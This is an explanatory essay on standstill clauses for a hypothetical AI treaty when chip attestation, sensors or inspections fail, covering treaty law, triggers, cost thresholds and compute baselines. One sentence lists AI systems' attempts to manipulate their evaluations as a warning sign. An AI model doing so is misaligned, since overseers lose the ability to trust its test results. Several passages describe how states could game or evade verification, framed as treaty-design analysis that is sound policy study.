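# Standstill and interim restraint provisions when verification of an AI treaty is degraded

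## AI treaty verification and the standstill clause

A standstill is a temporary duty not to start or expand named activities while a means of verification is not working. In a treaty limiting AI development, those activities might include large training runs (the long computations that produce a new model), the installation of new AI chips or the construction of data centers. The duty applies to every party, including those that have fully complied with the treaty, and ends when that means of verification works again. Standstills are a form of interim restraint, a term for all temporary limits, binding or voluntary, that parties observe until a fuller arrangement is working.

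Under nuclear treaties, states could count large physical objects. A forbidden AI model would be made in a data center that looks much like any other, and the finished model would fit on a few storage drives. To detect a violation, states would have to rely on a mix of chip features, measuring devices and human sources. Most of these methods are new, and engineers could find a defect in any of them even if no one had cheated. A standstill clause sets out the parties' obligations to each other from the discovery of a defect until its repair.

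### Where diplomacy stands

As of December 2026, no treaty limits AI training. Drafts exist, including one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, but governments have agreed on much less. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China decided to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The dialogue covers model testing and serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Governments could one day use a channel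 like this to report that their chip checks have failed, but the United States and China currently share no such checks.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent added that American labs needed to keep their technological lead. The next meeting is due in mid-December in Miami.

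The current proposal nearest to a standstill comes from the AI developer Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined possible legislation for the most advanced AI. One of the proposal's five principles is a "speed limit", which would require a developer that has trained a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to help build the next. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14 for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) attributed the gap to investor pressure and the race among labs. During those 14 days, Anthropic keeps the new model out of research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it, as Parekh explained in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026).

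Anthropic's wait is a form of interim restraint but not a standstill. It begins when a developer finishes a model and ends on a fixed date, regardless of the state of verification. In his essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and asks the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls on chips.

### Six layers of verification

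Rival states are unlikely to accept limits that only one of them keeps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, gives the most detailed public account of how they might check each other. It covers large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months. Verifiers must confirm that declared computing was what its owner claims, and they must rule out undeclared computing, whether in a known data center or a hidden one.

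Baker and colleagues propose six layers for verifying an AI treaty. Each layer is a set of similar checking methods that, if fully built, could show on its own whether the parties are keeping the rules.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-chip security features | The chip logs traces of its own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
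| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data moving between chips and compare it with declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total computing; trusted machines check that declared work is accurate and adds up to that total | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers |
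| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through a protected route | Depends on how many accomplices there are, and how loyal |
| Interviews of personnel | Interviewers look for inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human, cyber and signals intelligence | More adversarial, and hard for third parties to confirm |

The last row overlaps with national technical means, the arms control term for a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the six layers, presumably because an image of a building's exterior reveals little about the computation inside.

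Most of the technical mechanisms in this table are still at the planning stage. Baker and colleagues judge that whistleblowing and interviews could give some assurance with little preparation, but that the chip features and external devices will probably remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes work at the scale of server racks. It reports that the hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot with network taps on one rack of Nvidia chips, and that the startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed in which a government-funded team attacks the mechanisms and publishes the failures as well as the successes. The post comes from the builders, so its optimism needs discounting, but the modest scale it describes is probably accurate. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also describes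 the available mechanisms as varying in maturity.

### How a layer fails with nobody at fault

Verification is degraded when at least one layer becomes unreliable while others still work. Cheating or ordinary bad luck can cause this.

Attestation is central to the on-chip layer of verification. An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about what it is and what it is running. In a typical design, the manufacturer places a secret key inside the chip. When the chip starts up, it computes a digital fingerprint of its software and signs the fingerprint with that key. A verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. If a researcher finds a way to read out the key, or a bug that lets altered software present the old fingerprint, verifiers can no longer tell false attestations from true ones on any chip with the same defect, even though the chips' owners have done nothing.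 Earlier attestations may also come into doubt, because nobody can be sure who else knew of the flaw or for how long.

A cryptographic break would do wider damage, because many chip designs from different makers may rely on the same mathematics to secure their signatures. Network taps would probably also need signatures to show that nobody has altered their recordings, so a single break could compromise two or three of the six layers at once.

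Confidence in the mathematics behind a cryptographic method can change within days. *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, a preprint that the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted in April 2024, described what Chen claimed was an efficient quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Most experts had believed these problems were too hard even for quantum computers. The claim didn't apply to the parameters of two American standards then in draft, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. On 18 April, eight days after posting, Chen acknowledged a flaw that invalidated the result. The American standards agency NIST finalized both standards that August. A treaty whose chips signed with a lattice method would have lost nothing, but for eight days its parties would have had to decide whether to keep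 trusting the signatures while experts checked the proof.

Inspectors can also lose access. On-site inspection isn't one of the six layers, but several of them need people on site to install and vet the taps and sensors and to conduct interviews in person. An epidemic, a nearby war or a fire could keep those people away. In March 2020 the United States and Russia stopped inspections under New START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, because of the coronavirus pandemic, and neither broke the treaty by doing so. The comparison with AI is loose, because missile forces change slowly enough that most of the old count would still be accurate after a few missed visits, whereas a data center could complete a whole training run in the same months.

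### What sets a standstill apart

A treaty might cap the size of training runs and allow any run below the cap, provided the parties declare it. It would measure size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers performed over the whole run. The cap would be permanent and would apply however well verification was working. If a layer of verification broke down, a standstill could add a further restriction for some weeks or months, stopping runs that the treaty normally allows, because verifiers might be unable to tell a run below the cap from one above it.

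Unlike a standstill, suspension lifts duties temporarily, and withdrawal lifts them permanently for the state that leaves. A standstill also differs from a sanction, which responds to a violation and applies to the violator, because it binds every party without presuming that any of them has broken the treaty. Negotiators would have to make this last difference clear in the text, because a government that expects to be treated as a suspect has a strong reason not to disclose a flaw in its own chips.

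### Three responses to a broken layer

The parties could keep the ordinary limits and carry on without the missing check, relying on the remaining layers to catch violations. The added risk depends on which layer is lost. If, for illustration, each of six independent layers misses a given violation half the time, all six miss it about 1.6 percent of the time, and five miss it about 3.1 percent of the time. Losing one layer then doubles a small risk, which hardly justifies stopping an industry. But if attestation misses only 5 percent of violations and the other five layers miss half each, losing attestation raises the chance of an unnoticed violation from about 0.16 to 3.1 percent, a factor of twenty. A cryptographic break that disabled both chips and taps would raise it further. Because the technical layers are still immature, a party that relied on redundancy today would mostly be relying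 on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

The second possibility is to release the parties. The best reason to do so is that states would have consented to limits on their own AI only because they could verify that others were accepting the same limits. Baker and colleagues warn that one-sided restraint could leave a state at a strategic disadvantage. A government that can no longer verify this has lost what it was promised, and release protects it from being the only one still complying. But release would also make the treaty easy to escape, because a party that wanted to leave would need only a broken sensor and a plausible excuse.

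The third response, a freeze, is justified because a delayed training run can still happen later, while a forbidden one can't be undone. A lab that waits two months can start its run two months later, but if a rival trains a forbidden model in that time, repairing the verification system won't reverse it. While nobody can tell allowed activity from forbidden activity, pausing both preserves the situation that the parties agreed to and gives neither side a head start if the treaty later collapses. The argument is strongest when the technical layers fail broadly but can be repaired quickly. In a broad failure, carrying on would mean trusting the other parties blindly, and releasing everyone from the limits would mean a race. The argument weakens with every further month of waiting, and it offers little if the remaining layers can't show whether the other parties are observing the freeze. For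 a small fault with five healthy layers behind it, carrying on looks better than a freeze.

### The law where a treaty has no such clause

If an AI treaty does not say what happens when verification is degraded, the general law of treaties applies, much of it set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. The treaty's limits continue to bind all parties after a flaw in verification is discovered, and a party seeking release needs a ground for suspension. All the parties can agree to suspend the treaty. Material breach (Article 60) is unavailable if no party has broken the rules. Temporary impossibility (Article 61) fits badly because a state can refrain from training a model even when no one is monitoring it. The remaining ground is a fundamental change of circumstances (Article 62), a plea that courts treat as exceptional.

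While a treaty is suspended, Article 72(1) releases the parties from performing it toward each other, unless they have agreed otherwise. Article 72(2) still requires them to refrain from "acts tending to obstruct the resumption of the operation of the treaty". This duty is the closest that general treaty law comes to a standstill during suspension.

Article 72(2) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires parties to refrain from acts tending to obstruct a suspended treaty's resumption, would work poorly as a freeze. Ripping out network taps or scattering registered chips to secret sites would plainly obstruct resumption, but a training run above the suspended cap is much harder to classify. A government could argue that the run had obstructed nothing because the cap could apply again the morning after it ended, even though the new model would still exist and the government's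 rivals might no longer want the treaty back. It could make the same argument about a hundred thousand newly installed chips. Article 72(2) contains no list of activities and no baseline record of chips, sites and running jobs against which to measure a freeze. It also applies only after suspension, when the ordinary limits no longer apply, whereas a standstill would keep those limits and add to them.

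It is unclear whether Article 72 of the Vienna Convention binds China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. China joined the Convention in 1997, but the United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, so the Convention does not itself govern a treaty between them. The State Department regards many of its provisions as customary international law, which binds states without ratification. The International Court of Justice took a similar view of Articles 60 to 62 in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, but did not mention Article 72 in that passage of the judgment. The duty in Article 72 probably binds both countries anyway, because it follows from the good faith that all treaties require. A government could still dispute this, but it could not dispute that it was bound by a freeze written into the AI treaty itself.

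## What starts a standstill and who decides

The fullest published text of an AI treaty is the fifteen-article draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It aims to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task until developers can do so safely. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, puts runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring, and requires owners to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.) No article is called a standstill, but several rules stop work, and three of them apply when verification fails.

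### The stopping rules in the 2025 draft

| Provision | What sets it off | What stops | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article IV(2)(e) | Monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behavior | One training run, or a class of runs | The technical body orders the pause and lifts it |
| Article IV(2)(g) | A party discovers a run above the thresholds | That run | The party must halt it; the technical body approves any restart |
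| Article VI(2) | Nobody can track a factory's AI chips, or nobody is doing so | AI chip production at that factory | The text names nobody for the halt; the technical body allows production to continue |
| Article VII(1)(d) | Nobody can verify compliance | Chips fitted with a remote off switch | The Executive Council |
| Article VII(3) | Current methods cannot give "sufficient assurance" about how hardware is used | The hardware in question | The technical body makes the assessment |

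Article VII(3) comes closest to a standstill. It requires operators to switch off hardware whose use nobody can verify, and inspectors or other approved means must continually confirm that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight treaty proposals and adopted this rule as their fallback for cases where monitoring leaves doubt. They expect it to work because the draft gathers chips into known facilities, where an operator can cut the power from a single point. But they assessed only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, so their confidence is little evidence that a government would obey.

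Unlike a standstill, the power-off rule burdens only the owners of hardware that nobody can verify. If the defect is in a chip that only Chinese data centers use, China has to turn those chips off while the United States keeps running its own. The rule may also apply outside rare emergencies. Under the draft, hardware that inspectors can't reach would probably be off from the start, because Scher and colleagues expect current chips to contain flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring. Until the technology matures, a cluster would need continuous on-site monitoring or would have to stay off.

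Article VII(1)(d) only lists remote disabling as one of the methods that the technical body may choose to use, and the method depends on chip features that engineers would still have to develop or retrofit. A remote switch might also rely on the same signing keys whose failure caused the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten found kill switches in four of their eight proposals, but in this draft only the Executive Council could use them.

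The two rules in Article IV deal with dangerous models and forbidden runs. The authority to pause "a class of training runs" is broad, but the technical body may use it only when monitoring points to worrying capabilities or behavior, so a failed power meter wouldn't qualify.

Another part of Article IV would work as a standstill, although it isn't written as one. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP begins, an American and a Chinese inspector must be physically present at the facility and approve the run in writing. If an epidemic kept inspectors at home, no new run above that size could lawfully start anywhere, but runs already under way could continue.

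### Two governments with a veto each

The draft's Coalition Technical Body answers to an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus, and each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. If the technical body concluded that attestation no longer worked on a widely used Chinese chip, Article VII(3) would require China to power off the affected hardware, but China could veto the conclusion. The United States could veto a similar conclusion about Nvidia chips. Both governments must agree to remote disabling, so each can protect its own data centers from it.

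A lawyer could argue that the veto doesn't apply here. Article III allows vetoes over "decisions", but Article VII(3) refers to what the technical body "assesses". If an assessment is a finding of fact, the duty to power off follows automatically and there is no decision to veto. The draft doesn't settle the point, and a government facing the loss of its data centers would surely argue that the veto applies.

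The veto rules also favor a state that wants to keep using its existing chips, even though those chips pose the greater risk when nobody can verify their use. Both governments must approve a new monitored run, but either can block a shutdown of hardware that is already running.

After a veto, the other government can raise a formal concern under Article XI. The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The matter then goes to the Executive Council, where the same two governments sit, and a challenge inspection also needs the Council's consensus. Article XII allows sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military action. Both require credible evidence that someone is working toward superintelligence in breach of the agreement, which a broken sensor does not provide.

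When delay poses a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. This emergency power doesn't cover chip-use verification, so the Director-General can't use it to order a switch-off. The Director-General could partly get around this by lowering the threshold for banned training from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, which would outlaw nearly all monitored training for thirty days. Honest developers would stop, but the chips would stay on, and inspectors would have to police the lower limit with the same broken verification layer.

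The draft also sets no deadline for repairs, which is odd because it sets so many others: 14 days' notice before moving chips, 24 hours to admit challenge inspectors, a new chip register every 90 days, and 12 months' notice of withdrawal. Under Article VII(6), the technical body must lead research on better verification and the parties must support it, but hardware switched off under Article VII(3) could stay off indefinitely.

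If Anyone Builds It's *Article III*, part of a companion draft on the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence, divides the power differently. It creates a council of fifteen states, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. Most decisions need a simple majority, and no state has a veto. The Director-General has the same thirty-day emergency power, but if the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours on keeping an emergency change, it votes. With the minimum ten members present, six votes would be enough, so the United States and China could both be outvoted. That would make it harder to block a justified freeze, but also much harder to get either government to sign. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV* gives states some protection against being held up by the agency, because they can appeal excessive delays over training runs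 to the Director-General or the council.

Miotti's (2023) *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* leaves these decisions to governments. Under the draft, the parties would negotiate an international agency later and settle disputes by consulting one another, so a standstill would begin with a negotiation. Unlike the MIRI draft, it requires each state to run regular tests showing that it can swiftly detect and halt dangerous AI development. This is useful because a government that has never rehearsed a halt may be unable to carry one out.

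### Four ways to start a freeze

A treaty could list technical events in an annex and require a freeze on activity as soon as one occurs. The list might include a published method for copying keys out of a registered chip, or the loss of inspector access for more than 14 days. Someone would still have to confirm that the event had happened, but no government would vote on whether it mattered. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, made a similar proposal for dangerous capabilities. The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, such as unusual growth in computing or increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their evaluations, and would slow or pause specified development steps when those signs appeared.

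The list is hard to write. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied the conditions under which a treaty might relax its limits and found that unambiguous conditions are generally less accurate. The same should hold for conditions that tighten limits. "A sensor has been silent for 72 hours" is unambiguous, but sensors also fall silent for harmless reasons. Suppose each of 200 monitored sites has a 1 percent chance per month of an innocent outage that long. The chance of at least one such outage somewhere is then about 87 percent every month, so a treaty that imposed a standstill on everyone after any single outage would keep them in one almost all the time. The list could instead require the same fault at several sites, but the standstill would then start later. The list would also miss any failure that its drafters hadn't imagined.

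Governments and companies can also game lists. A government that has privately found a flaw in a rival's chips could withhold it until the week before the rival's largest run, then publish it. One that wants to avoid a freeze could restore each sensor at hour 71. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy a relaxation condition regardless of its purpose, and they would have just as much reason to work around a condition that starts a freeze.

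A technical body making a finding, as in Article VII(3), can take account of context. Its experts can tell a power cut from tampering and respond to a failure that nobody has seen before. But they can be slow. Cryptographers needed eight days to find the error in the April 2024 preprint on lattice problems, even though it was public and many of the world's specialists were reading it at once. Experts could take far longer to assess a suspected flaw in a secret chip design, and a veto could then cancel their finding.

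The experts' incentives are mixed, too. If the body takes the blame for a missed violation but doesn't bear the cost of idle data centers, it will tend to call for freezes too readily. In the MIRI draft, however, both governments must agree to appoint the Director-General and to renew the four-year term, so a Director-General who wants a second term has a reason not to offend either government. Finke adds that states may disagree with an expert council about which risks matter and how cautious to be, and may see its power as a limit on their sovereignty.

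The quickest trigger is a declaration by one party that it no longer trusts a layer of verification. It needs no consensus, and it lets a government act on intelligence that it can't show to anyone. It is also the easiest to abuse, because a state that is behind in AI would gain from stopping the leader whenever the leader was about to pull further ahead. The declaring state has to freeze its own activities too, but this discourages false declarations only if its own losses are large. Honest governments will also raise false alarms when they rely on a single source. A declaration may come too late or never, since a state that is exploiting a flaw won't announce it, and a state that has found one in its own chips may fear suspicion. The inspectors' approval rule in the MIRI draft similarly lets either government block new runs by withholding its signature.

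Arms control has some experience with one-sided declarations. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may withdraw if it declares that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Finke cites North Korea's withdrawal, which the United Nations doesn't recognize as legitimate. A disputed standstill would have milder consequences, since the declaring state stays in the treaty and accepts limits on itself. But because a standstill is much less drastic than withdrawal, governments would probably declare one more often.

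The parties could instead accept a short provisional freeze, perhaps 14 days, while experts examine the facts. It would start on modest evidence and end unless someone confirmed the problem. A freeze based on a false alarm would then last two weeks at most, and a veto would matter less because the freeze would begin before anyone had time to use it. But if the experts need a month, the freeze ends while the question is still open, and whoever was exploiting the flaw carries on. A state could also abuse the provision by starting a new 14-day freeze every month, which would keep its rivals frozen for 168 days a year. The MIRI draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one party's territory, and a treaty could cap provisional freezes in the same way and bar a second freeze on the same facts.

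Of these options, the best way to start a standstill seems to be a provisional freeze triggered by either a listed event or a preliminary finding by the technical body. Extending the freeze past the first deadline should require a full finding. To prevent one government from vetoing that finding, drafters could provide that it stands unless both governments reject it. Either government might refuse this clause because it would lose the power to protect its own chips.

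### When a freeze is worth its cost

Whoever decides will need a standard. A simple one is to freeze when

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the layer is broken and that someone is exploiting it, H is the harm that a month of exploitation would do, and C is the cost of freezing for a month. The left side is the harm that a month's freeze can be expected to prevent, assuming that the freeze works.

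The numbers in this example are illustrative. An engineer reports a way to copy signing keys out of a common AI chip. Experts think there is a 60 percent chance that the method works. Intelligence agencies think that, if it does, there is a 5 percent chance that some state is already using it. The chance that a state is using a working method is therefore 3 percent (p = 0.03). If a month of undetected cheating would do $300 billion of harm, the expected harm is $9 billion. A month's freeze costs $5 billion, so the parties should freeze. Two weeks later, laboratory tests lower the chance that the method works from 60 percent to 20 percent. The expected harm falls to $3 billion, which is less than the cost of a month's freeze, so the freeze should end.

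With these figures, the break-even probability is $5 billion divided by $300 billion, or about 1.7 percent. A freeze ordered at that probability would be correct even though nobody would have been cheating in about 98 cases out of 100. Governments would have to explain this to their companies beforehand, because a well-run standstill clause will look like repeated false alarms.

The example assumes that the freeze works, which is a large assumption because a state prepared to exploit a broken verification layer may well ignore the freeze too. If the freeze prevents only half of the harm, its benefit falls from $9 billion to $4.5 billion, which is less than its cost, and the parties should carry on without one.

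Agreeing on H would be harder still. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 percent chance of human extinction as unacceptable. On that view, H is enormous, the break-even probability is close to zero, and almost any report of a flaw justifies a freeze. A government that sees AI mainly as an industry might put H at a few billion dollars and never freeze. It may be easier to negotiate the break-even probability itself, say 2 percent, and write it into the treaty, since each government could reach that number by its own reasoning. Estimating p would still require both engineers, who can judge whether a chip is broken, and intelligence agencies, which would hold most of the evidence that someone is exploiting it. The MIRI draft requires the technical body to give Washington and Beijing everything it learns, but places no equally broad duty on them to share what they know with it.

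The harm also changes over the life of a treaty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that both pause advanced AI development. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader keeps its lead only if it can detect the cheating and respond before the follower catches up. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. In Gan's example, which assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. A three-month decision procedure would use a quarter of the available time at the start and more than half after two years.

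Gan's figures also give a rough estimate of how much monitoring the parties could lose and still deter cheating. In the model, a state stays honest if the rate at which monitors would expose a violation is at least 0.383 divided by the catch-up time in months. This threshold is 0.032 findings per month at the start and 0.044 after a year. The most that either country would pay for is 0.056. Two countries that had bought that much could lose about 43 percent of their monitoring at the start, but only 20 percent after a year and none by month 19. A broken layer that the parties could reasonably ignore in the first months might therefore justify a freeze in the second year.

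These numbers come from a scenario, and Gan had no evidence for some of its payoffs. The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive gain in itself. In the same calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader's frozen level, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. If only finishing first matters, H is much smaller and the case for quick freezes is weaker.

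### The tests for provisional measures

The International Court of Justice has long had to decide whether to stop something before it knows who is right. Article 41 of its Statute allows it to order provisional measures, which temporarily protect the rights of either side while a case is pending. The Court first checks that it appears to have jurisdiction, then that the right the applicant claims is at least plausible and that the requested measure is linked to that right. There must also be an urgent risk of irreparable harm, meaning that the harm could occur before the final judgment.

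These tests apply fairly well to a broken verification layer. Instead of a plausible right, the test would require a plausible defect, backed by more than a rumor but short of proof. Urgency would depend on whether someone could exploit the defect before experts finished examining it. Harm would be irreparable if it involved a forbidden model.

An applicant must pass every one of the Court's tests, whereas under the formula p × H > C, a very large harm can make up for a very small probability. The Court would probably reject a request based on a 2 percent chance of harm, because it looks for a real and imminent risk. It also does not separately weigh the burden on the party it restrains. The Court's tests may be good enough for a provisional two-week freeze, since the burden is limited and nobody has had time to estimate probabilities. A freeze that runs for months should have to satisfy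 the formula as well.

In 2006 Argentina asked the International Court of Justice to make Uruguay suspend construction of two pulp mills on the river between them. The Court refused by 14 votes to 1, finding no imminent threat of irreparable damage, and noted that Uruguay was building at its own risk. In 2010 it ruled that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify and consult, but the mill built in the meantime kept operating. Refusing a freeze can therefore decide the practical outcome, whatever the final ruling. The analogy is limited because Argentina could watch the mills and test the water, while outsiders can't observe a training run in the same way.

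The International Court of Justice can issue interim orders quickly, but it has no means of enforcing them itself. In March 1999 Germany asked it to halt the execution of a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, in Arizona. The Court issued its order the next day, but Arizona executed him anyway. In 2001 the Court ruled that such orders are binding. In March 2022 it ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, 18 days after Ukraine applied, and Russia continued them.

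An AI treaty would have to borrow the International Court of Justice's tests for interim orders without relying on the Court itself. China doesn't accept the Court's general jurisdiction, and the United States ended its own acceptance in 1986, so neither could bring the other before it unless the treaty or a separate agreement allowed this. A technical body with inspectors already inside the data centers would also be better placed than judges to see whether anyone had obeyed. The treaty could copy the power of the Court's president to act before the judges meet to consider a request. The president may call on both sides to avoid any step that would make a later order pointless. A Director-General with the same power could ask both governments to hold off on new training runs for the few days needed to decide whether a provisional freeze is justified.

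## Which activities are frozen

A workable freeze covers things inspectors can count, such as the operations in a training run or the chips in a register, rather than imposing a general duty to stop "advancing AI". A treaty could freeze, from mildest to most severe, new training runs above a certain size, the installation of new chips, the construction and power connection of data centers, or all use of chips that nobody can verify. The choice depends heavily on how fast a given number of chips can finish a run.

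### How fast chips reach a threshold

The size of a training run in FLOP is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed the run achieves (utilization), times the seconds it lasts. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and about twice that at 8-bit, so at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization it achieves about 990 trillion. At that rate, sixteen H100s perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second and reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Scher and colleagues consider this precision and utilization realistic but somewhat optimistic. The table gives their times for larger clusters and how much computation each cluster could do during a 60-day freeze at the same speed.

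| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | FLOP in 60 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 8.2 × 10^22 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 5.1 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 5.1 × 10^26 |

The MIRI draft doesn't require owners to register clusters of up to 16 H100s. If a standstill banned every run above 10^22 FLOP, two H100s in an office could break it within 60 days, and inspectors wouldn't know where to look. Drafters could lower the registration limit to a couple of chips, which would cover university labs and small firms, or raise the standstill threshold to about 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s would take 73 days to reach. The higher threshold looks better for a two-month freeze, and the 10^22 threshold could still apply inside registered data centers.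 In six months, though, 16 H100s can perform 2.5 × 10^23 operations, so a long freeze would need a higher threshold or a lower registration limit.

Large data centers may have difficulty accounting for chip use precisely enough to rule out a forbidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data center records what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 14.4 million chip-hours in 60 days, so its owner would have to explain 98 percent of them to rule out one run of that size. For a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the figure is 99.8 percent. A lower threshold is therefore safer only if the accounting is precise enough to rule out the smaller runs.

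### From training runs to whole data centers

Freezing new training runs prevents developers from making more capable models and lets existing services continue. Owners can still add chips and conduct any number of small runs. The rule has to count all the operations a developer uses to train one model after a fixed date. Otherwise, a developer could split a large run into ten permitted ones. The rule also has to cover further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each, and the MIRI draft sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of such models.

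An installation freeze caps each party's computing capacity. If capacity doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 60 days without new chips prevents growth of about 26 percent. But the freeze does not prevent a forbidden run on chips already in place. It could be written as a countable rule that the H100-equivalents in service must not exceed the baseline and that owners may replace a failed chip only with one of the same model. Memory needs a limit too. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) revised the draft's definition of a registered cluster to include any with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, regardless of its speed.

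A large data center usually takes a year or more to build, so halting construction for two months has almost no effect on what anyone can train in those months. A construction freeze matters more if repairs to the verification system take longer. The freeze is most naturally defined in megawatts, for example by barring parties from switching on any new power connection above one megawatt. An H100 draws 700 watts, so a megawatt can run at most about 1,400 of them, and fewer once cooling is included. But about 195 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 60 days on less than 140 kilowatts, far below any practical limit on connections. Owners could also install more efficient chips at an existing site without using more power, so a construction freeze needs to be paired with a freeze on installing chips.

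The most severe option is to stop all use of unverifiable chips, as the draft's power-off rule does. Counting is simple because the permitted number of running chips is zero. The rule prevents forbidden training on those chips, but it also stops the chatbots, translation and medical software that run on them, and it doesn't affect unregistered chips.

A possible middle course is to use Article VII(4) of the draft, which lets the technical body restrict the speed of chips, their numerical precision or the bandwidth between them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and outside links that can carry text but not the data that training requires. A group of 128 H100s needs 91 days to reach 10^24 FLOP alone, so an isolated group couldn't finish a banned run in a 60-day freeze. Better methods of distributed training would weaken that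 protection by making it easier for groups to train together across the slow links.

For a short standstill, it seems sensible to freeze both training runs and installation, and to limit bandwidth or order a shutdown only for the chips the defect affects. Construction can probably continue for the first several months of a repair.

### What counts as already there

Each of these rules compares the present with a baseline. Scher and Thiergart would set it by counting chips at a starting date, using declarations and inspections or factory monitoring, and then tracking them. The MIRI draft gives parties 120 days to register every covered cluster. MIRI's own timetable is slower: clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest over two years. A standstill in the treaty's first year would therefore start with a good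 record of the large sites but an incomplete record of the rest.

If the baseline for the freeze is the day it begins, anyone who learns of it in advance has a reason to install more chips first. If the baseline is the last quarterly register, the record may be 90 days old. At Gan's growth rate, capacity could have risen by 40 percent since then, and owners would have to switch off chips they had installed lawfully. A better baseline might be the day a party or the technical body first reported the defect, with an updated register due within a few days. A state that discovered the defect privately could still rush to install chips before reporting it.

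Chips in transit are easier to handle because the draft requires notice and approval of every transfer, which gives inspectors a list of shipments. Those shipments could continue to their destinations and go into sealed storage, registered but unpowered. The draft also treats broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. This stops an owner from replacing a "broken" chip and then repairing it. The baseline needs to list the remaining construction steps for half-built sites. Builders could finish a roof to keep out the rain but not install racks or switch on the transformers.

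### The 2013 freeze on Iran's nuclear program

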